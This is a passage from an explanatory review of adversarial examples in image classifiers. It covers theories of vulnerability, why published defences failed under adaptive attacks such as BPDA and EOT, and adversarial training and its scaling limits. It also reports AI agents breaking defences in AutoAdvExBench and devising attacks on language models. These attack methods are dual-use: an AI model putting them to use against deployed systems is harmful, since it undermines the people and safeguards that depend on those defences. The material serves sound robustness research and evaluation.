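Suppose $p$ is 95%, $\eta$ is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 moves each one's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The classifier that averages them is right only 0.13% of the time under this attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

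No cleverer classifier can avoid the problem in this dataset. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against shifts of 2η is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

This limit is about 2.6% at a clean accuracy of 99.87%. When the strong feature and the weak ones disagree on unaltered data, the weak ones are almost always right. A highly accurate classifier must therefore follow the weak features, which the attacker can reverse.

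Yang and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images don't share the structure of the toy dataset, which lets an attacker make one class look like the other. In the image datasets they measured, images from different classes were more than twice the usual attack budget apart. If that holds for all images of those classes, a classifier that gives every altered image the label of the nearest class would be both accurate and robust. They blamed the gap between accuracy and robustness on current training methods.

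The separation between classes is strong evidence that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict at small budgets. But it doesn't provide a way to find the ideal classifier, because measuring the distance to the nearest class requires knowing all the images in each class. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a toy dataset in which perfect accuracy and robustness are possible together, but ordinary training finds an accurate classifier that isn't robust. The training method can therefore cause the conflict even where the data don't require it.

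### Too little data or too small a model

Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust classifiers need more training data. In their main example, each class is a cloud of points around a centre in $d$ dimensions. The noise can be so strong that one training example estimates every coordinate of the centre poorly, yet still points in roughly the right direction. That is enough to classify ordinary points well because the errors in different coordinates mostly cancel.

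An attacker can make those errors add up instead. To resist an attack with a fixed L∞ budget, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. The square root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. These figures show how the requirement grows and are not estimates of how many photographs a real classifier needs. In a second example, with black and white pixels, the need for extra examples disappears if the classifier first rounds each altered pixel back to black or white.

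Bubeck and Sellke instead considered the size of the model, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They measured sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a model's output relative to the L2 size of the change in its input. A model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions very closely has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

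$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ training examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the number of values in each example. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images of 150,528 values each, so a smooth fit would need about 190 billion parameters. ResNet-50 has about 25 million, and the formula $\sqrt{nd/p}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters, gives it a sensitivity of about 87.

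The result requires the data to satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data. Points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy it. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains why the proof needs this condition to give a useful result about sensitivity. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), the bound without it is only of the order of $\sqrt{n/p}$ and does not depend on the number of dimensions. For ResNet-50 the bound would be about 0.2, which hardly constrains the network.

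Even with isoperimetry, it is unclear whether today's image models are too small, because the answer depends on which dimensions count. If photographs vary in only about 20 dimensions, roughly what Salvatore and colleagues measured for a class of ImageNet photographs, the first formula gives a sensitivity of about 1 for ResNet-50. The bound also implies only that a small model must be sensitive. A large one may still be sensitive if training doesn't lead to a smoother solution.

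### More features than neurons

A recent explanation concerns how networks store features. Researchers often describe a network's internal activity as a sum of directions, each representing a feature such as "has fur". If features rarely occur together, a network can store more of them than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, where activating one feature slightly activates the others that overlap with it.

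For example, suppose an attacker can change each of many features by at most 0.05, and 100 of them overlap with the target feature at a cosine of 0.1. Raising the target directly adds 0.05 to its reading. Raising the other 100 adds $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, ten times as much. Ordinary images rarely activate so many overlapping features at once, so the network normally works well.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, using small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Training the networks on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, reduced both.

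Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a layer's activity into separate features. In the last part of the classifier, ordinary images activated an average of 126 features, and images altered with PGD activated 351. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of more robust classifiers more accurately, which suggests that features overlap less in those classifiers. But they had no way to change superposition directly in a real classifier, so they could not measure how much of the weakness it causes.

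In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the number of dimensions a small network had for representing its classes. When it had enough to keep the classes separate, all 1,000 attack attempts failed. When it had too few and the classes overlapped, attacks succeeded, and their direction closely matched the one predicted from the overlaps. The rate at which attacks transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data pushed the networks toward the same arrangement of classes.

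Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would shift the scores of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the wider network, so something other than overlap must explain most of their structure. The two-dimensional layer also reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 89.3% to 58.7%, so it is a poor model of a normal classifier. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but don't claim that it is necessary.

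Other evidence contradicts the simple version of the theory, in which adversarial training works by reducing superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated how many neurons a layer would need to store its features without interference. Adversarial training sometimes increased this number while making the network more robust. The number tended to rise when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and to fall when the task was hard or the network was small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that tests with artificial bottlenecks apply only to the bottlenecks tested.

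### Are people fooled too?

People classify the same high-dimensional images as these networks, so a complete explanation should also account for how people respond to adversarial examples. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels. The alterations, developed to fool several image classifiers, made people choose the wrong label more often than the same alterations applied upside down. Brief viewing mattered because it left people little time to look again.

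*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found an effect without such a tight time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of the same picture and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat. They picked the copy altered toward "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. This supports the idea that some of the patterns that attacks exploit occur in natural images and weakly influence people too.

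But a slight bias in a forced choice is very different from confidently mistaking a vase for a cat. The comparison is also unequal, because an attacker can calculate the gradient of a network but not of a human brain. These experiments therefore tested only whether attacks designed for networks also affect people, not how well people would resist an attack designed for them.

Experiments on whether people can guess a network's wrong answer have produced conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people's guesses reliably matched the network's labels for several types of image, including patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement was weak, and that it fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and label options. Some people apparently made educated guesses from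 superficial features such as colour. The effects on perception are therefore better evidence than the guessing experiments that people and networks share a weakness.

### What the explanations imply for larger models

Several of these explanations fit together. The dataset of Tsipras and colleagues contains many weak features that improve accuracy, and an attacker defeats the classifier by making small effects add up. This example therefore combines the linear explanation with the one based on non-robust features. Superposition could explain how a network stores those features.

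*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tried to connect the last two. Elimadi trained small networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After adversarial training, the networks had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. This result is less surprising given the size of the attack, which was about five times as large as the strongest signal a weak feature could carry, so keeping the weak features would have done little to improve the networks' performance.

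Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to how it appears in images, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, a wider network trained on the same images should be harder to fool, provided it uses the extra space to separate its features. If fragile features in the data are the main cause, a larger network trained only for accuracy will keep using them and may find more.

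The linear explanation gives no reason to expect larger models to be more robust, since adding parameters doesn't necessarily make a network less linear. Under the sphere theorems, a larger model is more robust only if it makes fewer errors, and even then the distance to the nearest error grows very slowly. Bubeck and Sellke's bound is the most favourable to larger models, but the size it requires grows with the number of training examples. Enlarging the model and the training set by the same factor therefore leaves $\sqrt{nd/p}$ unchanged.

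## Why have most proposed defences failed?

Published defences against adversarial examples tend to fail in the same way. The designers add something that distorts or removes the gradient, standard attacks stall, and they report high robust accuracy. Other researchers then design an attack against that particular defence, known as an adaptive attack, and most of the robustness disappears. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

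Audits of several defences at once revealed many of these failures. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, whose designers all claimed robustness against attackers with full access. Seven relied on obstructed gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

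Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020. As *AutoDojo* (2026) points out, the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, so their attacks must have been too weak. Designers are at a disadvantage because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a designer has to show that none does.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks the gradient if it stops the gradient from pointing toward nearby adversarial examples without removing those examples. For example, the classifier discussed earlier gives an image scores of 5 for "panda", 3 for "badger" and 0 for "bus". If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the classifier still gives every image the same label as before, so every adversarial example still works. But the probability of "badger" drops from 12% to about $e^{-200}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are then zero too, so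 PGD has no direction to follow, and a careless tester would count the image as robust.

The attacker can undo this by dividing the scores by 100. Other defences need different workarounds, and Athalye and colleagues developed one for each of three common causes of unusable gradients: steps that have no useful derivative, randomness, and long chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

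### Transforming the input

Many designers try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, for example by compressing the image as a JPEG or reducing the number of colours. The defended system computes $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is the input image, $g$ is the transformation and $f$ is the classifier.

Suppose $g$ rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 115, 116 and 117 all become 128, so the gradient at 116 is zero. But 111 becomes 96, so lowering the value from 116 to 111 in the image lowers it by 32 at the classifier's input. Rounding therefore prevents an attacker from using the gradient to find this change, but it makes the attack stronger for values near a threshold.

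Athalye and colleagues get around the missing gradient with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real transformation to get the classifier's answer. When calculating the gradient, the attacker pretends that the transformation left the image unchanged, which is roughly true because $g(x)$ looks like $x$:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

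Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still finds an adversarial example. If the transformation alters its input too much to be treated as "no change", the attacker substitutes a smooth function that approximates it. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. When computing gradients, the attacker replaces the sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a ramp.

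Against defences that transform images at random, attackers use EOT, the method behind the printed turtle, to average out the randomness. One defence at ICLR resized each image at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, giving about 12,500 possible combinations. Its designers called an attack on a larger range of combinations "computationally impossible". EOT needs only a small sample of them at each step, and it reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

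Newer systems have the same weakness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, and people could notice the perturbations. Both defences gave some protection against the uninformed attacker, but an operator would have to keep them secret to benefit.

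### Detecting and rejecting

A detector doesn't try to classify an altered image correctly. It only has to flag the image so that the system can reject it. The attacker then has to fool two components, but a detector is usually also a network with a gradient. If $D$ is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker can look for the perturbation within the budget that maximises

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta).$$

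The first term pushes the classifier toward a wrong answer, and the second pushes the detector toward accepting the image. The attacker increases λ if the detector still flags the image and reduces λ if the classifier still gives the right answer.

An attack can sometimes defeat a detector without taking it into account. One detector in the 2018 audit measured how far an image lay from its neighbours, a property called local intrinsic dimensionality. Athalye and colleagues targeted only the original classifier, but they kept altering each image until the classifier gave a wrong answer with high confidence. The detector missed these images. It had apparently learned to recognise examples that barely cross the decision boundary, which many attack algorithms produce because they stop as soon as the label changes.

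A working detector would also leave the system without the correct label. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, point out that a car can't discard an altered stop sign, because it still has to stop. They propose attacking the suspicious image again until its label changes, then taking the new label as the unaltered image's label.

### Purifying with a generative model

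A more ambitious defence uses a generative model, trained on natural images, to replace the input with a similar but more natural image. This is meant to remove the perturbation and leave the object. PixelDefend did this pixel by pixel. Its designers thought an attack through the whole process was impractical, because the calculation was long and the gradient vanished. Athalye and colleagues avoided that gradient by using BPDA again, treating PixelDefend as though it returned the image unchanged.

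| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Best of five input transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

*Results from Athalye and colleagues. The defences use different datasets and budgets, so the rows are not comparable with one another.*

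Thermometer encoding even made adversarial training less effective. A comparable model with adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy against perturbations of the same size, but adding the encoding reduced this to 30%, because it forced the designers to train against a weaker attack.

Defense-GAN, which the audit only partly broke, replaced each MNIST digit with the closest image its generator could produce. Athalye and colleagues searched over the input $z$ of the generator $G$ and found images $G(z)$ that looked like the original digit but got the wrong label. Perfect purification would have left these images unchanged, because the generator could already produce them. Defense-GAN's imperfect purification altered them, which happened to stop the attack, so better purification would have made the defence weaker. A second attack, which used BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

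Newer purifiers use diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. DiffPure adds noise to the image, which masks much of the perturbation, and then removes the noise in many small steps. Calculating the exact gradient through all these steps ordinarily requires storing the intermediate results of each one, and the random noise changes the gradient each time. According to *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), these obstacles have made purifiers hard to test. Recent attacks save memory with checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest.

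The attacker may not need to know which purifier a system uses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks prepared on one diffusion purifier transferred to other purifiers at a perturbation budget of 4/255. DiffPure visibly changed the attacked images, but they remained adversarial.

### What AutoAttack tests and what it misses

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, and it became the common test researchers needed, one that didn't depend on how hard a defence's designers tried to break their own work. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) lists its four parts. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the ordinary loss and the other with the difference of logits ratio loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change, as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradient.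 An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

The second loss deals with the scaling trick described earlier. It divides the lead of the correct label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

For scores of 5, 3 and 0, this ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. For 500, 300 and 0, it is 200/500, again 0.4. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so it can no longer hide a model's weakness.

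But AutoAttack can't adapt to a defence its designers didn't foresee. The standard version doesn't average over a defence's randomness or replace a component that has no useful gradient. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several papers showing that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers for this reason, and that PGD with EOT tests them better.

A result with AutoAttack also depends on what the researchers attacked. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* measures how well purification restores the right answers on images altered to fool a fixed ImageNet classifier. This tests an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier, so it provides little evidence of how well purification would work against one who does.

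### One defence from claim to refutation

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that seemed more promising than most. The network receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise and small shifts, and many of its layers make their own predictions. The researchers had noticed that when an attack makes a network mistake a dog for a car, the intermediate layers often still represent a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions by first adjusting the scores so that no single layer or label dominates, and then using a middling score for each label, such as the third-highest across layers, so that one layer's bad error can't decide the result.

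They reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, at ε = 8/255. They used no adversarial training, and their CIFAR-100 result was 5 percentage points better than that of the best existing method. They also showed that strong attacks on the model produced recognisable pictures of the target class instead of noise, and took this as a sign that the model processed images more as people do.

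In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found that the loss was extremely uneven around each image, with many small peaks and dips where a gradient search gets stuck. To check the original evaluation, they retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, then ran the original attack on the retrained model. The attack found an example only 60% of the time, so it was clearly too weak.

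Their own attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, which gave a usable gradient, and averaged over the random noise. They transferred the resulting images to the real defence, refined them with a few more steps, and repeated this refinement several times. None of these techniques was new. Even plain PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack had, to 54.0% on CIFAR-10 and 34.6% on CIFAR-100.

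*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) identified an error in the refutation. Each repeated round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the change could grow by another 8/255 every round, up to 160/255 after twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected their figures.

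| Measurement at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim, AutoAttack | about 72% | about 48% |
| AutoAttack, repeated with the released code | 62% | 48% |
| Adaptive attack, with the error | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Adaptive attack, corrected | 11% | 14% |

*Results from Fort and Lakshminarayanan (first row) and Zhang and colleagues (the rest).*

Fort reports a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model. He is right that the defence has some robustness, but even his figure is less than half the original claim. He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience an altered picture of a house and a few possible labels, most chose "road", as the model had. This evidence rests on only two pictures and a limited choice of labels.

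The recognisable pictures turned out to be poor evidence of robustness. Robust models often produce them, but so can models with almost no robustness, as Zhang and colleagues note.

### Can AI agents break defences by themselves?

If breaking a defence mostly takes careful use of known techniques, an AI agent might be able to do it. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test this with 51 defences from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed limit, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The researchers suggest counting a defence as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy.

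In the first version, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defences, breaking 11 of the 51, or 21%. It got 31 to run in a usable form, obtained a gradient for 22, and made a single-step attack work on 13. When a defence obstructed the gradient so that PGD went in the wrong direction, the model never found a correct fix. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a programming library. In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real ones and 87% of the teaching exercises.

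These figures are more than a year old and probably understate what current agents can do. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the related task of attacking language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining known ideas. If agents can do the same for image defences, designers will have an easy way to attack their own work before publishing it.

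### How to judge a new claim

Researchers who claim that a model is robust should state the dataset, the budget, the attacker's knowledge and the resulting accuracy, so that others can test the claim. Athalye and colleagues argue that the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training method and be able to submit queries. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, because a model isn't more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

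The most informative part of the paper is usually its account of adaptive attacks. It should identify which components might obstruct the gradient and explain what the attacker replaced them with. The designers should run these attacks after finishing the defence, just as they would hold back test data until the end. A long list of standard attacks does not replace them. Morimoto and colleagues, for example, tested their method of correcting labels against up to seven attacks. The method assumes that adversarial examples lie close to a decision boundary, so the relevant test is an attack that deliberately moves them far past it.

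A paper can also overstate robustness by reporting only the average accuracy under the strongest single attack. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 50 of 100 images. Robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone. But if the attacks succeed on different images, an attacker who can try both succeeds on all 100, and the correct figure is zero. Evaluators of a randomised defence should also retest each successful adversarial image with fresh random draws.

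Some signs of gradient masking are visible in the reported numbers:

- a single-step attack works better than one with many steps;
- an attack without access to the model works better than one with full access;
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed;
- a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful;
- accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

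Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. With adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy against its designers' full-access attack but only 67% against images made on another model (a transfer attack). This matters because an outsider attacking a product would often use a transfer attack, which a masked gradient doesn't stop. However, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that a defence can mask its gradient without showing any of the five signs, so passing this check doesn't prove that a defence works.

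Claimed refutations need similar checks, starting with whether the final images stay within the budget when compared with the originals. Public code and weights make this possible. Fort found the error in the attack on his defence by reading the attack's code. Until outsiders have been able to check a new defence in the same way, its reported accuracy is best read as an upper bound that is likely to fall. The exceptions are defences that have a mathematical proof or rely on adversarial training that others have already tested thoroughly.

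## How much does training on adversarial examples help?

Adversarial training alters images to fool the model as it trains and teaches it the correct labels for them. The two defences that held up in the 2018 audit both used this method, and it remains the most reliable way to make an image classifier harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 has risen from 44% for a 2017 model to about 74%. On ImageNet it has reached about 60%, though only at ε = 4/255. Even the best models therefore misclassify many attacked images, and they usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than comparable models trained without this method.

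### An attack inside the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising the loss on the worst version of each image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The designer chooses weights that minimize the loss (the outer minimum) when an attacker alters each image to maximize it (the inner maximum). No program can find the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it.

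1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current weights. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
5. Discard the altered images and repeat with the next batch.

The program needs new perturbations every time because the old ones targeted weights that have since changed. A model trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples could learn to handle those and remain just as vulnerable to others.

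Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update, so training with ten attack steps takes eleven pairs of passes per update instead of one. The computation rises less than elevenfold because the attack needs gradients only for the image, not for the weights, so its backward passes take about half as much computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) count computation in units of one forward pass. An ordinary update takes 3 units, while adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes 23, nearly eight times as much. The variant they used, TRADES, takes 27, nine times as much.

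### TRADES

The loss in Mądry and colleagues' method depends only on the altered images. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and adds a penalty if the model's answer changes nearby:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ stands for the model's probabilities for each label, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if they are the same.

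Suppose a model with two labels gives the right one a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the altered one. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the penalty is 1.13, about ten times the ordinary loss. The model still labels both images correctly, but training pushes it strongly to make its two predictions more alike. A designer who cares more about ordinary accuracy can choose a smaller β.

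*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of robust classifiers, most of them adversarially trained. An early edition lists Mądry and colleagues' model with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A TRADES model with the same architecture has 84.92% and 53.08%, so its clean accuracy is about 2 percentage points lower and its robust accuracy 9 points higher. Other training details may account for some of that difference.

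### Overfitting to the attack

A model can also learn to resist the attack used in training without becoming much more robust to others. This is a particular danger with single-step attacks, which take little compute, because the model can learn to mask its gradient. One large step then fails to fool the model, but a search in small steps still succeeds.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a mild version of this problem. Its largest transformer reached a robust accuracy of 43.78% on ImageNet when trained against a single-step attack, lower than a smaller model from the same family. Training it against a two-step attack raised its robust accuracy to 47.60%, above the smaller model's.

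Models can also overfit to the training images. Leslie Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 that robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, while it keeps rising on the training images. Stopping near the peak made Mądry and colleagues' simpler method about as robust as TRADES. The ranking lists Rice and colleagues' model at 53.42%, although it used a larger network than the TRADES model. They had measured 58% with their own attack, almost 5 points higher than the AutoAttack result.

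### Progress since 2017

To keep gradient masking out of the ranking, Croce and colleagues exclude defences that use randomness, have gradients that are generally zero, or run an optimisation for each image. For each model, they list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found with AutoAttack or an adaptive attack.

| Benchmark | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
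| | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| | Larger network and extra photographs, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| | Better generated images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| | ResNet-50, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| | WideResNet-50-2, 2020 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
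| | XCiT-L12, 2022 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| | Swin-L, 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

*Results from Croce and colleagues, except the 2017 row, which comes from the early edition of RobustBench.*

Which model is best depends on the attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names MeanSparse the leader on both benchmarks, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. MeanSparse modifies a trained model to suppress small variations in its internal features. Croce and colleagues list the same two models at 73.10% and 58.92%, below the leaders in the table. The lower figures probably come from an adaptive attack, since suppressing small variations can also obstruct the gradient.

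Robust models still have lower clean accuracy on ImageNet than comparable ordinary models. The robust Swin-L in the table beats the ordinary ResNet-50, but Swin-L is a much larger and newer network. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, and the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more reliable, because more than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons had to use a related architecture. *A Light Recipe* trained three transformers on ImageNet with and without adversarial training, which lowered their clean accuracy by between 7.7 and 8.9 points.

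For a service that classifies a million ordinary images a day, a drop of 8.5 percentage points in accuracy means 85,000 more mistakes a day. The service makes these mistakes whether or not anyone attacks it, but adversarial training helps only during an attack.

### What produced the gains

Training data made a large difference. One network, WideResNet-70-16, appears in the ranking several times with different data. Trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it had 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. When the same research group added other photographs, the figures rose to 91.10% and 65.87%. In 2021, a version trained with generated images reached a robust accuracy of 66.10%, and images from a better generator raised it to 70.69% in 2023. These results fit the argument by Schmidt and colleagues that robust classifiers need more data than ordinary ones.

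Robust accuracy also rose with network size. In the 2021 experiments with generated images, it was 58.50% for a small network, 63.38% for a medium one and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16.

On ImageNet, how researchers trained a network mattered at least as much as its size. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed a record of 38.61% with the Swin-B network. Training lasted only ten passes through the data, to save time, with five attack steps per update. Another group's Swin-B reached 56.16% the following year. Longer training probably explains part of that gain, but the second group's method also differed in other ways.

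Bartoldson and colleagues found that the model that held the record for robust accuracy in 2023 was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same computation, they trained a network less than a third of its size on more images and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their record of 73.71% required a larger network, about 500 million training samples and more computation.

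### The limits of scaling

To find out how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues ran more than 200 training runs on CIFAR-10, with networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters and generated datasets of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For generated images as good as real ones, one of these formulas is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48,$$

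where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. They convert the loss to robust accuracy with the formula $1.2575 - 0.7496 \times \text{loss}$.

With 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the three terms are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.48, which corresponds to about 74% robust accuracy. Doubling both the network and the dataset raises robust accuracy to about 77% and takes four times the computation. As both grow without limit, only the last term remains, and robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Halving the distance to that limit takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, or more than 350 times the computation.

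Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading AI processors of the time. The estimate is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude, since all their experiments together used a little over $10^{22}$ operations. It also applies only to the training methods and type of network they tested. But it is strong evidence that more computation alone won't solve the problem with those methods, even for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

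### Altered images that people misread too

Part of the predicted limit may come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Even with no time limit, the people's average accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the altered images than on the originals.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some no longer showed anything clearly. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. For example, AutoAttack altered a picture of a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse".

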